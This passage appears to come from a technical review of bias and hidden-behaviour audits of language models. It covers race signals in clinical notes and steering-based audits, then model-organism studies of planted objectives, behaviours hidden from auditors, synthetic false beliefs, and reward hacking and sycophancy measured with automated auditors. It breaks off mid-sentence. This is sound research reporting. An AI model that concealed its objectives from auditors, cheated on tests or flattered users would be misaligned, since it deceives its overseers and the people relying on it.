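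Deleting every mention of race from clinical notes may not keep it out of a model's decisions, because a model can still infer race from the remaining text. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes about 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, then trained classifiers to distinguish Black patients from white ones. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen white patient, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

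Some clues were medical. "Sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, who have higher rates of sickle cell disease and asthma. Other clues may reflect what nurses notice or choose to write down. "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although there is no clinical reason for Black patients to bruise less. Among married women, 64% of white patients had notes that mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

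When 42 physicians read redacted notes, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that a human supervisor probably couldn't tell if a model was relying on race. But the physicians all saw the same ten notes. The classifier had got four of these right and four wrong, and was unsure about two. It would also have scored about 50% on them, so this isn't a fair comparison of people with models.

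To test whether clues to race left in redacted notes could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation in which they randomly labeled half of 4,028 real patients as having an imaginary condition that required treatment. They then assigned the treatment more often to white patients. A simple classifier trained on the redacted notes recommended the treatment less often for Black patients. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in its recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10.

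The simulation shows how a model could reproduce biased treatment without being given anyone's race. It doesn't show that any hospital's model does this, because the researchers invented the biased treatment decisions.

### Word predictions in ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT is a language model that fills in hidden words. Its developers started with BERT, a general model, and trained it further on MIMIC notes. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested it on 98 sentences from those notes. One sentence was "Staff noted that the [DEMOGRAPHIC] patient appeared [MASK] throughout the morning shift." Soetan filled the first gap with a description such as "black female" and measured the probability of various words in the second. For words about behaviour and cooperation, the score of a word $w$ in sentence $S$ with description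 $D$ was

$$\log P(w \mid S, D) - \log P(w \mid S, \text{white male})$$

A negative score means the model assigns the word a lower probability for that group than for white men. A similar comparison covered words about who makes decisions, such as "requested". The table lists the 17 differences Soetan reports as statistically significant.

| Word | Less likely than for white men | More likely than for white men |
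|---|---|---|
| agitated | Black men, Black women | Hispanic men, Asian men |
| confused | Hispanic men, Hispanic women | |
| refused | Black women, Hispanic men, white women | |
| requested | Black men, Black women | Asian women |
| agreed | Black men, Black women | |
| declined | Black men, Black women | |
| presented | | Black women |

Soetan interprets these results as showing a tendency to portray Black patients as less active in their own care. The result for "agitated" runs against the stereotype of Black patients as aggressive.

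Most of these differences are weak evidence. The paper reports that all 17 survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but two have p-values of 0.050. Under the correction it names, a p-value of 0.050 would pass only if every test in the set were significant, and the appendix mentions tests that weren't. If the correction had covered the full word lists for all seven groups, probably only three or four results would have survived, all for "requested" and "agreed" in Black patients.

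The paper's main claim is that the model mostly amplifies bias rather than inheriting it from the training data. To test this, Soetan compared the direction of each difference with how often the word appears in notes about each group. The directions were opposite in 21 of 32 comparisons.

"Refused" appears 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients. ClinicalBERT made the word less likely for Black patients, whereas a model that amplified this pattern would have strongly favoured it.

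A split of 21 to 11 is also not far from chance. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, even if all the comparisons were independent, which they aren't. The paper also calls all 32 comparisons significant findings, but its tables list only 17.

The word counts appear to be tiny. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which fits counts of zero to eight in a sample of about 2,100 words. The rates for "agreed" are 5.38 for Black patients and 5.17 for white patients. The first rate fits seven occurrences in about 13,000 words. With one fewer occurrence, it would fall below the rate for white patients, and two of the contradictions would become matches. The rate for "compliance" is higher for Black patients in the main table but higher for white patients in an appendix.

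The audit gives some evidence that a racial description changes ClinicalBERT's predictions, but little evidence of where the change comes from. Even accurate counts wouldn't settle this, because a model predicts a word from its whole sentence, and Soetan acknowledges that overall frequencies ignore this context. ClinicalBERT could also have inherited associations from the general text used to train BERT, before any training on clinical notes. Running the same sentences through BERT would help to distinguish these associations from those learned from the notes.

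### A latent for Black identity

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations for each discharge summary into latents, recorded the highest value of each latent, and trained a probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race.

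In each model, the latent that best predicted race responded to mentions of African-American identity. Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

The public descriptions of the latents come from general text. One latent was labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions from clinical examples.

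The Black latent was strongly active on the words "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure during pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

To test whether the latent affects answers, they strengthened it while the model read summaries of 500 hospital stays. If $z_r$ is the latent's value and $z_{\max}$ is the largest value of any latent on that input, the new value was

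$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt told the model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why.

| Model | Change in share of "yes" answers, Black latent | Change in share of "yes" answers, white latent | Answers naming the patient as Black | Answers naming the patient as white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
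| Gemma-2 2B | +0.51 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2 9B | +0.80 | +0.09 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

(The last two columns show how often the model named the race that matched the strengthened latent.)

These effects are very large, but they don't measure how much a model's answer would change if a note described the patient as Black. The latent also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it may have suggested a violent history as well as a race. Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ partly because it produced many "yes" answers on a separate set of 100 notes. They also had to take the white latents from later layers, because the middle-layer candidates responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell". Adding each race to the text and asking the same question would give a fairer estimate.

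Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' explanations for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the 2B model originally wrote that the note didn't mention race and answered "no". After steering, it identified the patient as African American and answered "yes", citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A clinician reading this explanation would probably think the answer depended on the patient's mental health.

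The prompt had already made the model write the patient's race on the first line, which may have made the model less likely to repeat it in the explanation. Even so, the explanation left out a factor that had changed the answer. If an explanation doesn't mention race, an auditor shouldn't take that as evidence that race didn't affect the answer.

### Removing the latent

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting the Black latent to zero. They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and to include each patient's race. The table shows the share of Black patients among 500 invented cases per condition. For comparison, they tried instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics.

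| Condition | Model | Original (%) | Without the latent (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 46 | 64 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85 | 52 | 71 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 73 | 84 |

Removing the latent had a larger effect than the instruction in all three cases. But Ahsan and Wallace chose conditions that strongly activated the latent, which favours removing it. They also count a lower share as better without saying what the right share would be.

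For a more realistic test, they gave the models real hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They wrote each case twice, once with a Black patient and once with a white one. They did the same with Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain medication.

They measured the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no", and subtracted the white patient's result from the Black patient's. A gap of 0.51 means the odds of "yes" are about 1.67 times as high for the Black patient, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 62%. This time they removed every latent they could link to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

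| Task | Model | Gap before removal | Effect of removal on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | Fell by 0.03 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | Fell by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

The 2B model was more willing to treat Black patients with pain medication, but the 9B model was less willing.

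Removing the latents in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the 2B model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easy to isolate in simple tasks but is spread out and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. Removing those concepts along with race would damage the model's medical reasoning. As the previous section showed, deleting one copy of a piece of information can also leave other copies for the model to use.

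A difference between the tasks could also explain the result. An invented case has to state a race, and the latent makes the model write "African American", so removing the latent directly changes the output. In the realistic tasks, the prompt already gives the race, and the model has to answer a different question. Removing the latent might stop a model from naming a race without changing what it associates with that race.

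Other research supports the idea that information about race is spread out. Ahsan and colleagues found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers, while race was more widely distributed, according to a summary of their study in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026). In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for neurons linked to race, using clinical sentences that state race or imply it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. When they reversed the effect of the most relevant neurons, some biased predictions changed but much of the bias remained.

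Many of those neurons also represented countries and languages. In all three models, indirect clues to white identity led to neurons associated with Russia. This probably reflects the Boston hospital's patients, since Adam and colleagues also found that "Russian" was one of the best predictors of white identity there.

### When race is medically relevant

Ahsan and Wallace didn't aim for demographic parity, in which the models would answer "yes" equally often for every group. Some conditions are more common in one group than another, and a model that ignored this could estimate a patient's risk less accurately.

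If two patients have identical notes, the evidence is equally strong for both, so by Bayes' rule any justified difference between their predictions must come from the prior odds. The 9B model's gap of 0.51 for fibroids would therefore be correct if the odds of having fibroids were 1.67 times as high for Black patients in the relevant population. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so a gap isn't necessarily an error.

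Ahsan and Wallace argue that the model shouldn't use prevalence, because the task is to find evidence in one patient's history. This is reasonable for a tool that searches records. But they asked the model whether the patient was "at risk", and a model could sensibly use prevalence to answer that.

When asked about pain treatment, a clinical language model should give the same answer for patients who differ only in race. Hospital studies have found that Black patients are less likely to receive pain medication than white patients with comparable pain, and a model that learned this pattern would repeat that failure of care.

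A model that reads every note in the same way can still produce unequal care if the notes are less complete for some patients. For example, if nurses overlook bruises on darker skin, the model will underestimate injuries in Black patients.

### Steering as an audit method

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into a general test for bias. The auditor first finds a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a concept such as gender, using texts that express it to different degrees. The method gives more weight to texts that the model itself associates strongly with one end of the concept. The auditor then takes a task, removes explicit mentions of the concept from the prompt, and changes the activations $h$ to

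$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ is how far the input already is from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ therefore moves every input to the same neutral starting point along that direction. The auditor raises $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fits a line to the model's answers. A steep line means the answers depend heavily on the concept.

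Cyberey and colleagues applied this to criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. In the credit task, models predicted whether loan applicants were a bad risk. The table compares steering with stating the applicant's gender in the prompt and with adding a first name that almost always belongs to one gender. Scores are in percentage points, and a negative score means women received fewer "bad risk" predictions.

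| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

Someone who tested Llama only by stating the applicant's gender would have found almost no bias. The names revealed a bias close to the one found by steering, so it can appear with ordinary inputs. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, stating the gender even gave the wrong direction. (The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because steering scores are slopes and the others are differences between groups.)

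The results are less convincing for race. In the trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. For the legal model Saul-7B, changing the dialect raised convictions by 2.91 points for Black speakers, but stating the speaker's race lowered them by 14.70. Steering raised convictions by 19.66 points with a direction taken from dialects, and by 4.62 with one taken from texts about racial identity. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering results agree in direction, but their sizes differ by a factor of four. They also didn't check these results against names, though they did for gender. A direction taken from dialects might partly represent informal speech.

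On the medical questions, most models' accuracy differed by less than one point between groups under both methods. The models included Med-Llama3, which is adapted for biomedicine. Exam questions have a correct answer and usually contain the evidence for it, so they leave less room for an assumption than a vague question about belligerence does. Equal accuracy also doesn't rule out differences in treatment advice.

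### Pain treatment in newer models

The largest recent test of clinical answers found little racial bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 general-purpose models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids in six new cases, and most configurations were also tested on 50 cases from Q-Pain. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name, since a model might respond more cautiously to an explicit label.

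Young and Matthews compared each group with white men on the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. When they corrected within each configuration separately, six remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients. On the Q-Pain cases, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were less precise, so differences of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible in some configurations.

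The study also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. Without this baseline, an auditor could mistake ordinary randomness for bias.

An audit that uses only one name per group can also mistake the effect of a name for racial bias. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but almost all of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. The average difference from Todd Walsh, the other white male name, was just 0.01 points.

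These results don't contradict the gaps that Ahsan and Wallace found in Gemma-2, an older model. Ahsan and Wallace's measure can detect a shift too small to change most answers. Gemma 3 12B offered opioids to 74% of white men in the Q-Pain cases, and a gap of −0.20 would lower that to about 70%, a difference that Young and Matthews' newer audit could easily miss. Young and Matthews also didn't analyse the models' written explanations or activations.

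A model may also disadvantage patients because of facts that often appear alongside race. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use harmfully changed patients' priority, while race did not. An auditor who changed only the patient's race would miss this effect, even in a model like Gemma-2 that represents race and cocaine use with the same latent.

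## Audits of models with planted assumptions

Young and Matthews found almost no racial bias in 17 models' decisions about pain. Either the models have little of it or the test missed it, and the audit alone can't show which. An auditor who finds six unwarranted assumptions in a model can't tell from those findings whether the model has eight, in which case the audit missed a quarter of them, or sixty, in which case it missed nine tenths.

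Researchers can plant assumptions in a model to measure how many an auditing method misses, as long as the auditor doesn't know what they are. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. False alarms are harder to count because the model also has assumptions from its ordinary training, so an unexpected finding could be a mistake or a real assumption that nobody planted.

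### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a system that rates a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

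*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams found the planted assumption by inspecting which latents of a sparse autoencoder were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal something the model has learned to hide only when it answers as the assistant.

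Three successes out of four is weak evidence because all the teams examined the same model. They also had different levels of access to it, as Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, so the result doesn't compare their methods on equal terms. People also can't repeat the auditing game once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor instead of teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B in which they had planted one of 14 behaviours. A few of these behaviours resemble domain assumptions, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, but most are habits, such as flattering the user.

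Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. After this training, many of the models readily described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also penalised answers that did, and it worked better.

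The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if at least one was correct. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the model has to do | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer questions | 35.5 |
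| Text completion, many prompts | Continue plain text with no chat format | 58.0 |
| User sampling, many prompts | Write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, many prompts | Continue a reply whose first words are fixed | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the auditor | As above | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri, another automated auditing system | Take part in prepared test scenarios | 30.9 |
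| Honesty steering | Answer with an "honesty" direction added to its activations | 22.3 |

For the "many prompts" versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. This made a large difference, although the underlying techniques were the same.

Five of the twelve tools used the model's activations. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training against disclosure, these five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had gone through KTO, they lowered it by three to four points. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

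The 58.0% for text completion depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models but helped much less on the others. When a document-trained model continues plain text, it may reproduce part of a document that describes the behaviour. Natural assumptions rarely come with such a description. For example, a chatbot may answer tax questions under American law even if no text in its training data describes this behaviour.

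The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses out of ten carry no penalty. Someone who received all ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

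In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools sometimes misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating those faults.

The agent could also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to identify an unknown behaviour from the same evidence.

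A tool can still improve detection for a particular model. The agent with chat alone detected one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after latents about governance and regulation led it to ask about policy. Prefilling with many prompts succeeded in 15.

### Planted beliefs about facts

A false belief is more like a built-in assumption than a habit is, because the model treats it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers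 then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

For comparison, they tried stating the fact in a persuasive system prompt, and editing the weights directly with a method designed to change single facts. They measured how deeply the model held a belief in three ways:

- Generality: whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
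- Robustness: whether it keeps to the fact when a prompt warns that its training contained something false, or when a second model argues against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: whether probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classify the planted fact as true.

Directly editing the model to plant a fact worked poorly throughout. Putting the fact in the system prompt made the model use it in related tasks, but the model often stopped using it when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents produced beliefs that usually survived such challenges, depending on how plausible the fact was.

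| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges | Strict probe told it from true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | Never |
| Event before that date | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league | Usually | For two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
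| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor could therefore conclude that the model had the assumption or that it didn't, depending on which task they gave it.

The results for recent events are less impressive than they look. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and planted claims that they hadn't happened, but the original model often already treated these claims as plausible.

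An ordinary truth probe classified most planted facts as true whether they came from fine-tuning or only from a system prompt, so it couldn't identify which beliefs survive an argument. For the strict test in the table, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then searched for any single direction that separated false statements from true ones. That direction may reflect something other than disbelief, such as words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

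Training a new model for every fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact. They put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after 100 training facts and 86% after 10,000. This method could make test cases much faster to produce, but the model dropped these beliefs more easily when a user pushed back than beliefs trained in one at a time.

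Their results also showed that the models with one trained-in fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of it. An auditor might notice this damage before finding the planted fact, and a naturally acquired assumption wouldn't produce it.

### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject can also change a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts $x_i$ through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of middle-layer activations:

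$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i) \right)$$

Averaging over texts keeps changes that are always present and cancels those that vary from text to text. If fine-tuning adds 2 to the activations along a "cake" direction in every text, the average change along that direction is 2. If it adds 2 only in texts about cakes, which make up one in a thousand, the average change is 0.002.

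Minder and colleagues converted the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations as the model generated text. For a model with planted facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with a baking method. They gave such results for each of 33 models to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the model had been trained on. A grader scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

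| Agent | Prompts it could send | Broad aim identified, grade 2 or higher (%) | Details identified, grade 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With traces | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with traces was more than twice as good as the chat-only agent at naming the broad aim and, by the paper's count, over 30 times better at naming the details. The second ratio is so large mainly because the chat-only agent almost never got the details right.

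Identifying the broad aim is also a modest achievement. An agent earned a grade of 2 for a planted false fact by naming its topic, such as cake baking. The topic would tell an auditor which domain to examine but not what the model assumes about it.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace direction with those of the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace were useful only for the fine-tuning data.

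Natural assumptions probably don't leave such a clear trace. A model picks up its American defaults from a large and varied body of text, and nothing in that training would lead it to represent American law while it processes a poem. Auditors also have no earlier copy of the model that lacks only this assumption to compare it with. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training. When they mixed the planted documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2, although some of the models also learned the false facts less well.

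But planted assumptions can also be harder to find. AuditBench's models had learned to conceal their behaviour, whereas a chatbot that defaults to American rules will show this to anyone who asks a question without naming a country.

### How the planting method affects the audit

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method alone affects how easily a behaviour can be read from a model's activations. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in models of about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, but the results of four activation-reading methods still varied greatly with the training method.

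Behaviours were often harder to identify when researchers built them into the stage of a model's original training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rather than adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to identify in models trained to imitate another model's answers. Building a behaviour into the original training is closer to how commercial models acquire theirs, so tests on ordinary model organisms, which have behaviours added afterwards, may overestimate how well the tools work.

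In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted the kind of assumptions that clinical audits look for. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included matching cases without the relevant trait, paired with the original answer, which taught the model to apply the bias only to the group concerned.

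These models had almost no readable traces, unlike the models of Minder and colleagues. One possible reason is that a bias that depends on the patient would hardly show up in an average over random web pages. Another is that Wang and colleagues trained the models only to choose an answer, not to write long documents, which may have left less of a trace.

An automated auditor then investigated 163 of the models. It recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three activation-based tools helped with race, but steering made the results for age worse. With ordinary prompts, the auditor tended to do better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). This is a concern because Ahsan and Wallace's steered models gave explanations that never mentioned race. The auditor also began with ten answers from cases where the bias applied, which made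 its task easier.

### False alarms

An auditor can find every planted flaw by reporting everything it notices, so a fair test must also count false reports. Liu and Yang ran such a test on 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The models were logistic regressions, decision-tree models and small neural networks, not large pretrained models. They used 25 facts about each patient and were trained on data from fewer than 12,000 patients.

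Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models and none in the other eight. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could request predictions for any patient it invented, but couldn't see inside the model and wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws.

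GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 successes in 24 independent tests, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's prompt listed the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind.

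GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program checked 1,089 reports against the models' actual behaviour, and 60% failed.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40 |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38 |
| Present for some patients only | 79 | 7 |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15 |

Most of the failed reports described something real but minor, though Liu and Yang sorted them only after seeing the results. The 15% that described something they couldn't find in the model are more serious.

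The order in which the reports listed problems helped only when the model had a planted flaw. Of the 69 successful runs, 68 listed the planted flaw first. But 21 of 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed wasn't in the model.

This matters more when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a flaw like the planted ones. At these rates, the auditor would rank the flaw first for about 9 of the 10 flawed models, but it would also report a problem for about 79 of the 90 clean ones. Only around 11% of its top-ranked problems would be flaws of the planted kind. Checking each problem against the model would raise that share to about 30%, and the rest would be real features that nobody had planted.

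Checking a reported assumption is much easier for a model that predicts risk from 25 inputs than for a chatbot. A program can vary one input while holding the others fixed and measure the change in predicted risk. Checking a report that a chatbot assumes American law requires a new set of prompts and someone to judge the answers.

### Auditors that depend on their instructions

An automated auditor's findings can also change with the background material it receives. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, in which one model invents a scenario, a second responds and others score the response. They measured sycophancy, compliance with harmful instructions and reward hacking, which here means cheating on an impossible coding task. They paired each of two auditing models with each of two target models.

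In some runs the auditor could browse a real software project, which earlier research had suggested would make its scenarios more realistic. With this access, average reward hacking scores (on a scale from 1 to 10) fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The remaining pairs scored near the minimum with or without the project, so they couldn't show a drop.

In other runs the auditor received records of how the target had behaved on a published test of reward hacking. Scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing the test. The abstract contained nothing about the target, but it may have given the auditor a better idea of how to provoke cheating.

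Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the increase from the records disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking differently. Each average comes from about 20 runs. The targets were ordinary models with nothing planted in them, so there was no known answer for judging whether 1.7 or 6.1 was the better estimate of how readily that model cheats.

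## Checking a model before deployment

Suppose a benefits office in Ireland wants a chatbot to tell residents which payments they might be able to claim. The office plans to use a pretrained model from an outside supplier and add its own system prompt. Most English text about benefits probably describes the rules of larger countries, so the office has good reason to check the model for assumptions based on those rules.

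### Writing down what the chatbot may assume

Cyberey and colleagues begin an audit by describing who will use a model and for what. They then write requirements, each about one concept, such as gender. An invariance requirement means that the output must stay the same when the concept changes, and a dependence requirement means that it must change. If $\bar S$ is the concept's average effect on the output and $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen by the auditor, the model passes when

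$$|\bar S| \le \epsilon \;\text{ (invariance)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad |\bar S| \ge \epsilon \;\text{ (dependence)}$$

The office also needs rules for what the chatbot should do when a fact is missing.

| Fact | If the user gives it | If the user leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Follow that country's rules or refer the user elsewhere | Use Irish rules and mention this |
| Living with a partner | Adjust the answer | Ask |
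| Household income | Adjust the answer | Ask |
| Date of the claim | Use the rates for that date | Use current rates and give the year |
| Ethnic origin | Give the same answer | Don't guess |

An Irish default would be a fault in a chatbot for the whole world, but it is what this office wants.

Averaging in the invariance test can hide errors. Suppose a foreign-sounding name raises the chatbot's estimate of eligibility by 10 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The average effect is zero, so the chatbot passes, even though the name changed every applicant's result. The office should also count how many answers change, and compare this with how many change when it sends the same prompt again.

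### Testing the defaults

The office can write its test questions much as Wang and Suresh did. They chose their topics by reviewing collections of legal questions and international governance frameworks. The wording must not reveal the country. A resident might ask, "Can I get Jobseeker's Benefit if I quit my job?" Jobseeker's Benefit is the name of an Irish payment, so the test version would ask about "unemployment payments" instead.

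The office should also test the original question, because real users often mention local names and a test without them could make the chatbot look worse than it is.

People should label at least some of the answers. Wang and Suresh avoided using a language model as the judge because it might have the same default as the model under test. A judge that defaults to American rules might label an American answer as generic.

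### How many tests are enough

Suppose the chatbot uses Irish rules in all 60 tests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

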